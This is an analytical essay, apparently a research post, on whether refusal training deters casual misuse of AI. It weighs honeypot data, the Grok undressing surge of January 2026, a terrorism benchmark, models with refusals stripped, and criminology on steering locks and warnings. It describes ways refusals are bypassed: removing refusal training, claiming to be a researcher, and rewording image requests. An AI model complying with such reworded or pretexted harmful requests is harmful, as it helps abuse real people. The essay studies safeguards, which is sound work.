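The front-door argument comes from a commenter on Panickssery's post who disagreed with her. The commenter also raised the main objections to the argument. People can easily share copies with the refusals removed, and models that run on a laptop will probably be quite good within a couple of years. If every company hosting open-weight models added classifiers, those would also add a lot of friction to misuse, so refusals would matter less. The commenter found it hard to say how this would turn out,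 and claimed only that refusals and classifiers are not equivalent on an open-weight model.

Panickssery did not dispute that refusal training stops some casual users. She replied that she cares less about non-catastrophic harm than about the benefits of AI that follows its users' intentions. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much casual harm matters, and they could still disagree about that with perfect data. Data could show how many people refusal training stops, but neither of them gave figures. The comparison to a lock is also imperfect, because a broken window lets a burglar into a single house, while anyone who finds a copy of a model with its refusals removed can use it. The commenter partly conceded this.

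### Image tools that comply by default

If most people who would do harm are unmotivated, a tool that puts nothing in their way should attract a lot of misuse. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms, examines such tools on Hugging Face Spaces. Spaces are free web pages where anyone can run a model without installing anything. In June 2026 the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these showed signs of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture.

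The researchers then tested nine models that power the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model a picture of a person and one plain request to undress them. The pictures were AI-generated to avoid harming anyone real. Seven of the nine models complied. They were tested directly, so a Space's own filter could still have blocked the result, but hardly any Spaces had one.

Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded the requests for a week to find out what people ask for. The Spaces were a honeypot that looked like working tools but always returned an error. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers had an AI model classify the requests and checked a subset by hand.

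The researchers classed about 790 of the requests (73%) as sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, or about six in ten of all requests. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Recognisable individuals accounted for 3.6% of all requests. The rest mostly showed people who weren't famous, although the researchers could not tell how many of them were real.

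Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they did not advertise theirs as tools for sexual images. That is reasonable for other unguarded image editors on Hugging Face, but the figure does not apply to people who edit images in general. Someone who wants to remove a background can use a phone or a mainstream chatbot. Those tools usually refuse to undress people, so the users they refuse have a reason to look for a Space. The sample may therefore include a good deal of displacement, in which people blocked from one method, place or tool move to another for the same purpose. The researchers could not check this because they did not ask users where they had come from.

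The error message may also have raised the sexual share. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they counted requests, not people. They removed duplicates, but a user who tried again in different words would count twice. Someone set on getting a sexual image is probably more likely to keep trying than someone restoring an old photograph.

Even so, the honeypot received several hundred attempts to undress somebody in a single week. Nobody had promoted the tool for this, and its pages told users not to upload personal information or content they had no rights to. This is evidence that plenty of people will do harm when it takes only an upload and a sentence. It is weaker evidence about refusals, since every user got the same error rather than a refusal. Image editors also differ from the chat models central to the debate, because a single image can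 be the whole harm, whereas someone who gets a text answer about a weapon still has most of the work to do.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a rare case where casual misuse can be compared before and after a company restricted a tool. xAI hosts Grok, so the company could change it at any time.

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Conger, Freedman and Thompson counted the images that followed, and AI Forensics sampled them separately in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

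| Dates | Access on X | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days to 30 December | Free | 311,762 images posted | Conger and colleagues |
| 25 December to 1 January | Free | About half of 20,000 sampled images showed people in minimal attire | AI Forensics |
| 31 December to 8 January | Free until the last day | Over 4.4 million images posted, at least 41% of them sexualised images of women | Conger and colleagues |
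| 13 to 14 January | Paying users | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire | AI Forensics |

The number of images rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. Conger and colleagues got their 41% estimate by running two AI models on 525,000 of the images and checking a selection by hand. They also reported a higher estimate, 65%, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted sexualised images of men and children. Musk had sued the group over earlier research on X, but a court dismissed the case and an appeal was pending.

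Grok could already edit images on 30 December. Musk's post made many more people aware of it, so awareness probably accounts for much of the jump. Tools for making such pictures had existed for years. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Videos on a forum aren't directly comparable to images in a feed, but the difference in scale fits the front-door argument, since many people who had never sought out a specialist tool used one when it appeared in an app they already had open. The role of awareness also suggests a risk for refusal training, since stripped copies may be little used partly because few people have heard of them.

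On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. On 14 January it announced broader measures to stop Grok from undressing real people (Mahima Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, Deutsche Welle, 2026). AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, so most of the fall it measured probably came before the broader measures.

Charging for access should reduce the number of images, but it isn't obvious why it should also reduce the share showing people in minimal attire. xAI may have added filters without announcing them, which is how AI Forensics interprets the change. People who pay may also ask for different things, partly because a payment ties an account to a name. By then governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and the outcry may have put some users off. There was no comparison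 group, so nobody can separate these causes.

The restrictions also left other routes open. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made pictures without a subscription on 9 January. AI Forensics, working with *Wired*, found that the app and website produced far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity. After the second step, TechSpot relayed a report from *The Verge* that people in Britain could still use free accounts to undress real women in images.

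None of these reports gives the number of users who moved from X to the app, so the episode can't be used to estimate s, the chance that a refused person gets the same help anyway. Even if every user had moved, the restrictions could still have prevented some harm, because the images on X appeared in public, often where the woman shown and people who knew her could see them. An image made privately in an app does less damage unless somebody shares it. A safeguard can therefore reduce h, the harm done by an attempt, without reducing the number of attempts that succeed.

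*Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates online abuse, compares Grok with other hosted tools. It notes that people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana far less visibly, and infers that even basic safeguards can help. ChatGPT filters unsafe prompts before it makes an image, and Google prohibits sexually explicit content. The inference is plausible but weaker than it looks, because Grok published its images while the other tools gave them to users privately, where abuse would be harder to see.

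CIR also found that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse on X. Heavy users may be more willing than occasional ones to look for another tool, which would make the average of s higher when weighted by images than by people. But they may have made so many images only because each one took seconds. The researchers found full or partial location data for 20 of the most persistent accounts, which they could not have done for people running a model at home.

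### One question to a text model

Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, has tested how text models respond to requests for help with terrorism. In a pilot he reported in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on its own list. Each test was a single question and answer, with no follow-up or trick wording, much as somebody might try a chatbot on impulse.

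The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but still supplied the content, so counting warnings as refusals would put the refusal rate at 72%. About a third of all responses gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what the testers could find through equivalent web searches.

Two of the 27 models were copies that other people had shared after removing the refusals. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model was given about the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused about 61% of the time. Hadley does not give refusal rates for the original versions of those two models, so the pilot can't show how much removing the refusals changed their behaviour.

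Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with about two-thirds of those about topics such as keeping an operation secret or planning one with AI agents. Hadley suspects that developers trained the models to refuse the questions they expected. An average value of q, the chance that a model refuses, can hide large differences between subjects.

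Hadley has a stake in these results. He directs both Tech Against Terrorism and the benchmark, and his article recommends that developers and governments adopt public safety benchmarks built by specialists, like the one his organisation is building. Tech Against Terrorism chose the prompts and graded the answers. It paid for the pilot itself, so no outside funder was looking for a particular answer, but alarming results help its case. People without that interest need to confirm the figures. Hadley calls them lower bounds because he allowed no second attempts. That is fair for persistent users, but a single attempt is about the right test for someone who asks once and gives up.

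The most useful result for casual misuse is that compliance varied with the reason the user gave. The testers asked for the same content while stating a wish to cause harm, giving no purpose, or claiming to be a researcher. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

Of 100 requests that openly stated a harmful purpose, 83 failed. At least 25 of those 83 would have succeeded if the user had claimed to be a researcher. So for people willing to change the reason they give, s is at least 25/83, or about 0.3, even if they never look for a stripped copy or another model. But up to 58 of the 100 requests would still have failed.

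These numbers also help test the commenter's guess that refusals prevent the majority of potential harm. If every request would do the same harm when answered, at least 50 of the 100 would have to fail permanently for the guess to hold. If nobody rewords a refused request, 83 have failed so far, and the guess holds as long as no more than 33 of them (40%) succeed elsewhere. If everybody rewords, 58 have failed, and no more than 8 of them (about one in seven) can succeed elsewhere. The guess therefore depends heavily on whether refused people type another sentence, which takes so little effort that comparing a refusal to a locked door may overstate the barrier.

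The calculation is limited because it treats the pilot's average as the behaviour of one model, includes the two stripped copies and covers only terrorism. Few people would tell a chatbot that they mean harm. Most casual users would probably make the request without giving a reason, and Hadley gives no separate compliance rate for such requests.

### After a refusal

Bouchaud and Semenzin, Hadley, and the Grok investigation all measured what people ask for or how models respond, but none tracked what people did after a refusal. Clymer and colleagues propose paying testers to try to get past safeguards, so the testers' times would show how long it takes someone who keeps trying, not how many people give up.

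There are a few hints that users reword requests after a refusal. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Some of the apparently reworded requests may have come from journalists or other testers. Musk encouraged people to try to get around the restrictions, asking on X on 14 January whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation".

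A modified honeypot could measure more directly how often people give up. Researchers could randomly show some visitors a refusal and others a neutral error, then count how many in each group tried again. This would help distinguish people who stop because a model declined from those who stop because the tool looks broken. The experiment would need a way to recognise returning visitors, which Bouchaud and Semenzin deliberately left out, and it could not track anyone who went to another site. Following people across tools would require volunteers who agreed to be observed, and they would be unlikely to make the requests that matter most.

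Researchers could give novices a task that resembles a harmful one, assign half of them a model that refuses and half a model that complies, and see who finishes. This would show whether refusals slow down people who have been told to persist. But the argument that refusals deter casual users is about people with little motivation of their own, so a trial that pays participants to keep going could make refusals look less useful than they are.

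Hadley argues that a model that complies with requests can contribute to harm gradually over a long conversation. It could correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt, or make a person who is radicalising alone feel that somebody takes the plan seriously. He thinks sceptics are wrong to look only for a single disclosure that lets someone build a device they otherwise couldn't. If he is right, a refusal can prevent harm even when the information is easy to find online, because a search engine would provide the information without the encouragement.

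This would lower s for people who turn from a chatbot to the web, but not for people who turn to a copy with its refusal training removed, which can offer the same encouragement with no interruptions. The pilot can't test the idea because it stopped after a single answer. Defenders of refusal training could look for this benefit, but they would need records of long conversations to show it.

### Criminals and stripped copies

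If front-door reasoning is right, criminals will look for a way round a refusal more often than other people do. The evidence mostly supports this. Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI web applications that ran on 543 models in total. They confirmed that 173 of the models lacked safeguards, and these came from 98 open-weight originals. The forum members who helped newcomers showed them how to build cheaper alternatives to the chatbots that criminals sell to one another.

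A market in paid criminal chatbots already existed, so if an open-weight model refused a forum member, they could buy access to one of those instead. Refusals prevent little in that case, and free copies with the refusals removed mainly save the person money. Lin and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 212 malicious services that identified only eight underlying models. A few models can evidently supply a whole criminal market, so a developer that trains its own model to refuse has little effect on organised crime while others remain available.

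Offenders who make child sexual abuse images go further and adapt models for this purpose. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that works to remove such material, found 202 custom models on a dark-web forum (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Some could produce likenesses of known victims. The foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Much of that rise must come from better video generation, and AI material remains a small part of what the analysts handle.

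The offenders in that forum were determined, and a refusal would not have stopped them for long. However, the Internet Watch Foundation warns that adapting a model no longer takes a specialist and that single applications can now produce such images with minimal effort. People who would never have joined the forum can then use what its members make, so the group that refusals might stop is shrinking for image models.

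Other criminals use unaltered models. Michigan Public reports that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and make deepfake child sexual abuse material despite the chatbots' safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Hadley's article doesn't separate models with refusal training removed from ordinary chatbots, or record how many of the attackers met a refusal.

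Both sides could cite the cases that involved ordinary chatbots. Defenders of refusal training could say that even violent people tend to use whatever tool is available, so better refusals in common tools would affect some of them. Critics could reply that these chatbots were already trained to refuse and the training failed. A record of each conversation would help settle this by showing whether the model refused, whether the attacker reworded the request, and whether the answer made a difference to the attack.

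Hadley expects stripped copies to become more important. He agrees with other terrorism researchers that terrorists favour cheap, accessible, simple technology and that many predicted uses of AI remain hypothetical. He thinks this makes stripped copies more worrying, because they have all three qualities. He acknowledges that organisations adopt AI slowly and that terrorist groups are not obviously quicker than others. Court cases won't show soon whether he is right, because arrests and prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier.

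## Evidence from physical barriers that are easy to get around

Criminologists have spent half a century recording what happens to theft, robbery and vandalism when someone makes these crimes a little harder, so they know more than AI researchers do about how people react to obstacles. Some of the barriers they studied were, like refusal training on open-weight models, easy to defeat.

### Changing the setting instead of the offender

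Much of this research belongs to situational crime prevention, an approach that the criminologist Ronald Clarke helped to develop at Britain's Home Office in the 1970s. *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997) defines it as measures that target a specific kind of crime and change the immediate surroundings so that the crime takes more effort, carries more risk, brings less reward or becomes harder to excuse. The College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime* summarises a 2003 list of 25 techniques in five groups, the first of which is increasing the effort.

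The approach grew out of research on institutions for young offenders. Home Office researchers found that whether a boy ran away or reoffended during his stay seemed to depend more on how staff ran the institution than on his personality or background. They reasoned that everyday crime might also depend on the situation.

Refusal training similarly makes an act harder without changing the person's intentions. It doesn't fully meet Clarke's definition, which calls for changes that are as systematic and permanent as possible, because anyone with the weights can undo it.

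Clarke and his colleague Derek Cornish used a loose version of rational choice theory to explain why small obstacles matter. They argued that people commit crimes to get ordinary things such as money, status, sex or excitement, and decide quickly, with limited information. Cornish and Clarke drew diagrams, but an inequality shows the logic. Suppose a person commits a crime when its value to them, v, is greater than the effort, risk and guilt it involves, c. A barrier that adds d to c stops only the people whose v lies between c and c + d. A small d can prevent a lot of crime if v is only slightly above c for many people, and almost none if most offenders badly want the result. The front-door argument for refusals assumes that many people are near this margin.

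Clarke thinks the approach also works against committed offenders. He credits baggage screening with virtually eliminating aircraft hijackings, and reinforced counters and similar measures with reducing robberies of post offices and banks. However, the airport or bank controls those barriers, so an offender cannot take them away and disable them in private.

### Whether blocked crime moves elsewhere

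The usual objection is displacement, the idea that a blocked offender will go somewhere else. Clarke's *Situational crime prevention* (1980) described the conventional view that physical measures only suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. The offender may change method, choose another target or turn to another kind of crime.

The share of blocked offences that reappear in an equally harmful form corresponds to s in the value formula. No study has traced every blocked offence to measure this share, but reviews give some idea of how often crime moves. Clarke cites Hesseling's 1994 review of 55 studies, 22 of which found no displacement. In the other 33, some crime moved, but never all of it.

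Guerette and Bowers published a larger review in 2009, covering 102 evaluations and 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and the opposite, known as diffusion of benefits, in 27%. Diffusion of benefits means that crime also falls in places or on targets that the measure did not cover. Clarke gives the example of a bus operator that put cameras on five of its 80 buses. Damage fell across the whole fleet, apparently because children believed most of the buses had cameras.

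The 26% shows how often crime seemed to move, not how much of it moved, so it isn't an estimate of s. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, and it recommends using the figures only as a general guide. The Center also says that the amount of displaced crime tends to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved. This implies a typical value of s below 1, though the Center doesn't give a number.

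Displacement is hard to measure. Barr and Pease noted in 1990 that displaced crime may spread so thinly over other places and types of offence that no study can detect it. Researchers can also attribute a rise in crime to displacement when it would have happened anyway. Clarke, whose book collects successful cases, acknowledges that some evaluations followed up for less than a year, which may be too short to catch offenders who adapt slowly.

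In some cases crime moved or escalated. When New York's buses began to require exact fares, robberies on buses fell and robberies in the subway rose. After the subway bullet-proofed its token booths, some attackers set them on fire. Clarke treats such escalation as an occasional failure, but it matters for any barrier aimed at people who might respond with something worse.

### Motorcycle helmets and steering locks

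In the early 1980s, West Germany progressively enforced a motorcycle helmet law meant for road safety, which also reduced theft. A thief could get around it by bringing a helmet, yet motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986. Clarke reports that car thefts rose by only a few thousand over the same period and that bicycle thefts ended up lower. Many motorcycle thieves had wanted a joyride or a way home late at night, and those who stole on impulse, without a helmet, now ran a much higher risk of being caught. Helmet laws had little effect on theft in the United States, where states applied them inconsistently.

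A steering lock stops anyone from steering a parked car without its key. British manufacturers fitted one to every new car from January 1971, but a practised person could get past it without much difficulty. According to *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994), a 1971 Metropolitan Police report claimed that traffic officers could overcome many of the locks when they removed illegally parked cars.

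In *Crime As Opportunity*, a 1976 Home Office study, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues examined how the locks affected car theft in London. In each of 23 police divisions, they took the last 20 cars recorded as stolen and the last 20 recorded as taken without permission in both 1969 and 1973. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9% of the sample in 1969 and 5.1% in 1973, although their share of cars on the road had risen slightly. New vans and motorcycles, which were not required to have the locks, became a somewhat larger share of thefts in their own categories, so the locks probably caused the change.

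The risk to a new car fell to about a third of its earlier level, while the risk to an older one nearly doubled. Mayhew and colleagues thought that some thieves had moved to easier targets. Theft was already rising, so the share of the increase for older cars that came from displacement is unclear. The locks clearly protected the people who had them, but they did not reduce the total. Police in London recorded about 80% more car thefts and unauthorised takings in 1974 than in 1970.

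West Germany required the locks on all cars and all but the slowest motorcycles by the middle of 1962, including those already on the road. Webb found that motor vehicle thefts were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Mayhew and colleagues had reported a 62% fall in car theft, but Webb explains that the German figures included motorcycles before 1963 and excluded them afterwards. Nobody has a separate figure for cars over those years. The locks seem to have done little to prevent motorcycle theft, since a thief can lift a motorcycle and wheel it away.

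Clarke suggests that German thieves lost their easy targets almost at once, so beginners had no experienced thieves to learn from. British thieves could keep stealing older cars while they gradually worked out how to defeat the locks and taught others. Open-weight models are closer to the British case, because even if every developer trained its next model to refuse, models without refusals would still be available. Model files don't wear out as cars do, though older models fall behind newer ones in capability.

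Webb also found signs that the locks stopped casual thieves more than committed ones. Over 10 to 15 years, a growing share of stolen vehicles in Britain were never recovered, which suggests fewer joyrides and relatively more theft for profit, though some of the missing vehicles must have been insurance frauds. The American evidence is weaker. In 1974, cars with steering locks were 58% of cars on the road and 45% of those stolen, but the cars without locks were older, and older cars may attract thieves for other reasons, such as where their owners park. The American rate of car theft fell soon after the locks arrived, but so did theft of property from inside vehicles, which a steering lock should not affect.

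### Engine immobilisers

An engine immobiliser prevents hot-wiring by blocking a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition. The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in new cars from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used the rule as a natural experiment, because a car's date of manufacture now determined whether it had an immobiliser. They analysed thefts of 24 car models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, allowing for differences between models, ages and years.

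Cars with an engine immobiliser had a theft rate 72% below that of cars without one. Part of the gap came from a 26% rise in theft of unprotected cars, though this estimate was imprecise. After allowing for the rise, van Ours and Vollaard put the net reduction at 46%. These percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls. Converted to ordinary percentages, the 72% becomes about 51% and the 46% about 37%. The journal version, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), gives a net reduction of 40%.

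The device worked best on cheap cars. Van Ours and Vollaard estimated that it reduced theft by about 70% in the two cheapest market segments and by about a third in the middle ones. For executive cars the estimate was 16%, with a margin of error that included zero. Their explanation is that people looking for a joyride or a lift home tend to take cheap cars parked on the street, while professionals want cars they can sell.

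*Reviewing the effectiveness of electronic vehicle immobilisation* covers 16 studies from four countries, 15 of which also found that immobilisers reduced theft, usually temporary theft more than permanent theft. Van Ours and Vollaard caution that much of the earlier work compared new cars with old ones without ruling out other reasons for the difference in theft. Their own study does more to rule these out, so its estimate deserves more weight than the number of studies that found a reduction.

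Total car thefts took longer to fall. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a UK Home Office review, compared countries that adopted immobilisers at different speeds. According to a summary by Russell Webster, who blogs about drugs and crime, immobilisers had a limited effect at first, because thieves turned to older cars, and a pronounced effect once most cars had them. If refusal training works similarly, one developer's use of it will do little to reduce total misuse while most other models still comply with harmful requests.

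Immobilisers were also a much stronger barrier than refusals are. For about ten years, thieves found them almost impossible to defeat and had to steal the key or tow the car. Unlike an immobiliser, a refusal can also block legitimate users. The immobiliser figures are therefore better evidence about which people give up than about how many a refusal would stop.

### Reducing access to a means of suicide

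Means restriction, which is making a dangerous means of harm harder to reach, has produced some of the most striking results in suicide prevention. In the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced the toxic gas supplied to homes with nontoxic natural gas. Clarke, drawing on his 1988 study with Pat Mayhew, reports that suicides involving domestic gas disappeared and that the country's overall suicide rate fell by about 40%. Few people seem to have turned to other means.

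Clarke gives two reasons. The gas had been in every home, and many people had no acceptable alternative. He also argues that suicidal feelings are often a response to a crisis such as a bereavement, and may pass as depression eases. Someone who gets through the crisis may not become suicidal again.

The evidence on causation is strong but has gaps. Mayhew and colleagues describe earlier research in Birmingham, where the suicide rate fell by 45% between 1963 and 1969, from 122 to 67 per million people. The national rate fell by only a little over half as much, and fewer deaths involving gas accounted for almost all of the Birmingham fall. But the Birmingham researchers, Hassell and Trethowan, suggested that hospitals had also become better at saving people, so some people may have turned to another means and survived. If so, the death rate would not reflect all of the displacement.

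The suicide rate among British men later rose somewhat, which critics could call delayed displacement. Clarke thinks it more likely that more men became suicidal for unrelated reasons. National rates alone cannot settle the question, because they don't show whether the men who died later were those the gas change had protected earlier.

This case contradicts the assumption that anyone with a serious motive will find another way. It applies only partly to refusals, though, because the gas changed for everybody and no household could restore the old supply. A closer parallel would be a person in distress who asks a chatbot about suicide, gets a supportive refusal and does not look for another model.

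### Which conditions carry over to refusals

These cases suggest four conditions under which a weak barrier prevents harm. Refusals meet some of them for some people.

The barriers worked best against people acting on a passing motive, such as wanting a way to get home. A delay can outlast such a motive but hardly affects someone who has been planning for months. Much image abuse looks impulsive, as the surge on Grok in January 2026 suggests, while organised fraud and weapons work are planned.

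Offenders switch targets more easily when they can tell which ones are unprotected. Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is, which helped thieves pick out cars without immobilisers. Clarke describes how thieves kept stealing early security-coded car radios they could not use, because they could not always tell which radios had codes, until manufacturers added a blinking light. A person whom one model refuses may not know which others will comply, but publishers label copies with refusal training removed as "uncensored", so anyone who thinks to search will find them. Among image tools, the substitutes are often one click away.

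A car thief has to deal with the lock on every car, but a user has to install a model with its refusal training removed only once. If installation takes two hours, a person who wants one image spends two hours to get it, while a person who makes 120 requests spends an average of one minute of setup on each. The barrier is therefore weakest against the heaviest users. It is weaker still if rewording a request is enough to get past a refusal.

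A thief without a helmet faced the problem at the moment he was tempted to steal. A refusal also comes at the moment of temptation if the person is using the released model. Someone who had already installed a copy with the refusals removed, perhaps for a harmless reason, is like a thief who always carries a helmet. In a planned attack, the refusal comes long before the harm, so the planner has plenty of time to look elsewhere.

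The table applies these conditions to several kinds of misuse. The entries are rough judgements, because nobody has measured them for AI.

| Kind of misuse | Impulse or plan | Substitute in view | Effort to get around a refusal | Refusal at the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised image of an acquaintance | Often impulse | Yes, free web tools | Very low | Yes |
| Threatening message written in anger | Mostly impulse | Yes, the person can write it | Very low | Yes |
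| A first attempt at a scam | Mixed | Other chatbots | Low | Sometimes |
| An established fraud operation | Plan | Paid criminal chatbots | Low, spread over many uses | No |
| Planning a violent attack | Mostly plan | Other models and the web | Low compared with the plan | Rarely |

A refusal can meet the conditions and still prevent little harm, as with threatening messages. The motive is often brief and the refusal comes at the right time, but the person can type the message without help. The model therefore adds little risk, and refusing prevents little harm beyond what a pause would prevent.

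Sexualised images fit the pattern of casual theft better. Many of the people who generate them seem to have a weak motive and could not easily make them without AI. But most of the image-editing models that Bouchaud and Semenzin tested complied, so someone refused by one model can try another. The steering-lock evidence suggests that refusals would protect few victims until most of the easily available tools had them. Unlike a car owner whose lock makes a thief choose another car, the person in the photograph gains nothing if a refusal makes the user switch tools.

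The effect of refusals is hardest to predict for people attempting their first scam. Some would probably lose interest after a refusal, as some joyriders gave up. Others already belong to a criminal forum, where they can ask how to get past it.

Established fraud and planned violence fit the pattern poorly. The nearest comparison is theft of executive cars, where even a device that thieves could not defeat for a decade had no clear effect. Clarke's examples of success against hijackers and bank robbers don't help much here, because they depended on barriers that offenders faced on every attempt.

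## Evidence from online warnings, blocks and copy protection

Many online barriers are much weaker than steering locks or immobilisers. A user can click past a warning in a second or get around a blocked website in a few minutes. They are therefore a closer comparison for refusals, which people can sometimes avoid by rewording a request or opening another app. Researchers have also tested several of these barriers on people who did not know they were in a study, so the results don't depend on what people say they would do.

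### Warnings on a fake website

Prichard, Wortley and colleagues reported the first of three Australian trials in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*. They built a working bodybuilding website and used social media to draw men aged 18 to 30 to it. The site carried fake advertisements for pornography that supposedly showed women just over the legal age. This legal material stood in for child sexual abuse material, which the researchers could not use for legal and ethical reasons. Of the 419 men who clicked on an advertisement, some went straight to the entrance page of a fake pornography site, and the rest first saw one of four full-screen warnings, chosen at random. The researchers counted clicks on the page's "enter" button, which led to a notice that the site was closed for maintenance.

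Of the 99 men who saw the warning that mentioned possible illegality and arrest, 48% tried to enter, compared with 73% of the 100 men who saw no warning. These figures come from CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of crime prevention programmes.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) used the same website with different bait: free pornography for men who uploaded their own sexual images of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One group also saw a short animation of a man being arrested. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a deterrent warning with two therapeutic ones, of the kind charities use to steer people towards anonymous help.

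| Warning | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after the warning | Share of would-be entrants stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest (2021) | 73% | 48% | 34% |
| Crime, text only (2022) | 60% | 43% | 28% |
| Crime, text and animation (2022) | 60% | 38% | 37% |
| One deterrent, two therapeutic (2024) | about 75% | 35% to 47% | about 37% to 53% |

The last column shows the fall as a share of the men who would have tried to enter anyway. About 0.5 to 0.7 of these men carried on, so s, their chance of getting the same thing anyway, is at least that share. It could be higher, because men who turned back may have found similar material elsewhere.

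Only the most effective warning stopped as many as half of the men who would otherwise have entered. The LessWrong commenter who compared refusals to a locked front door guessed that refusals do better than that, preventing most potential harm. Refusals could stop more people than warnings because they withhold the content, while a warning leaves the "enter" button in place.

These trials had only about 100 men in each group, so the true gap in the first one could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 38 percentage points. The 2021 and 2024 results may not be independent, because the two papers probably share the same unwarned men. The 2024 paper's published odds ratios imply a rate of 73% for its unwarned group, which also had 100 men. *Chatbots and warning messages* (Smith, 2024) describes a single experiment with one control group and seven messages, the same number of messages as in the two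 papers combined.

The men who saw a warning also had to get through one more screen than the others, and no trial included a group that saw an extra screen without a warning. Some of the men may have left because of the delay rather than the message. This hardly matters for refusals, since a refusal both delays the user and gives a message, but it matters more to a developer deciding how to word one.

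### The warning on Pornhub

In February 2021, Pornhub's British site began showing a warning page when someone made a search that its owner, Aylo, associated with child sexual abuse material. Aylo added a simple chatbot with prewritten replies in March 2022. Both explained that the material is illegal and directed people to Stop It Now, the anonymous helpline of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity. These measures were closer to a refusal than the honeypot warnings were, because users had to make a different search to continue.

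Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, analysed data up to August 2023, by which time the site had displayed the warning more than 4.4 million times. In the one year with detailed records, about 2.18 million sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of those triggered only one. Users carried on despite the warnings in 5,637 sessions. That is about 0.26% of the total, although the evaluation also gives a figure of 0.15%.

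The 82% does not show how many people the warning stopped, because the researchers had no data from before the warning appeared and could not tell how many people would have made a single search and moved on anyway. The figure also counts sessions rather than people. A session lasts as long as a tracking file stays in the browser, so somebody who uses private browsing and comes back the next day counts as two sessions that stopped. Some of the searches were ambiguous. A person who learned which words triggered the warning could also have reworded their searches to avoid it, and this would have counted as a success.

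The chatbot gives a slightly better test, because Aylo switched it off for four weeks in July 2023 and left the warning in place. The share of searches that triggered a warning was 0.101% in July 2021 with the warning alone, 0.080% in July 2022 with the chatbot added, and 0.088% in July 2023 with the chatbot off. Scanlan and colleagues found these differences statistically significant. But the months are a year apart, and Aylo had changed the warning's wording shortly before July 2023. Smith, who writes for the charity that runs the helpline, acknowledges that the evaluators considered the period too short to analyze reliably.

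People's behavior after the warning is more encouraging for defenders of refusals. In more than a third of the warned sessions, the person's first action was a search that triggered the warning. Scanlan and colleagues found that these people typically stayed on the site and watched other videos. Many seem to have accepted an immediately available legal substitute. The researchers could not see whether they also went to other websites.

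### Filters and warnings on search engines

In 2013 Google and Microsoft began filtering search results for child abuse material and showing warnings. Chad Steel of George Mason University found that searches for the material fell by 67%, The Independent reported. According to SiliconANGLE (2015), searches for it did not change over three years on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had taken no such measures.

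The Yandex figure is useful evidence about displacement, because searches there should have risen if many of the people whom Google and Microsoft blocked had switched to it. Those people may have gone elsewhere, though, and Steel warned that people were still using unfiltered search engines. The fall also began in July 2013, before the companies announced their measures late that year and before Google's warning appeared in November. Publicity, or filtering that the companies had not yet announced, may have caused some of the fall.

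Until February 2025, Google's warning mostly told people how to report illegal material. The new version emphasises the consequences of looking for it and links to confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared about 697,000 search sessions in nine countries that got the new version with about 372,000 in five countries where Google shows no warning but still filters the results. The study measured how often people searched for such material again in the same session, and whether that rate changed more in the nine countries than in the five.

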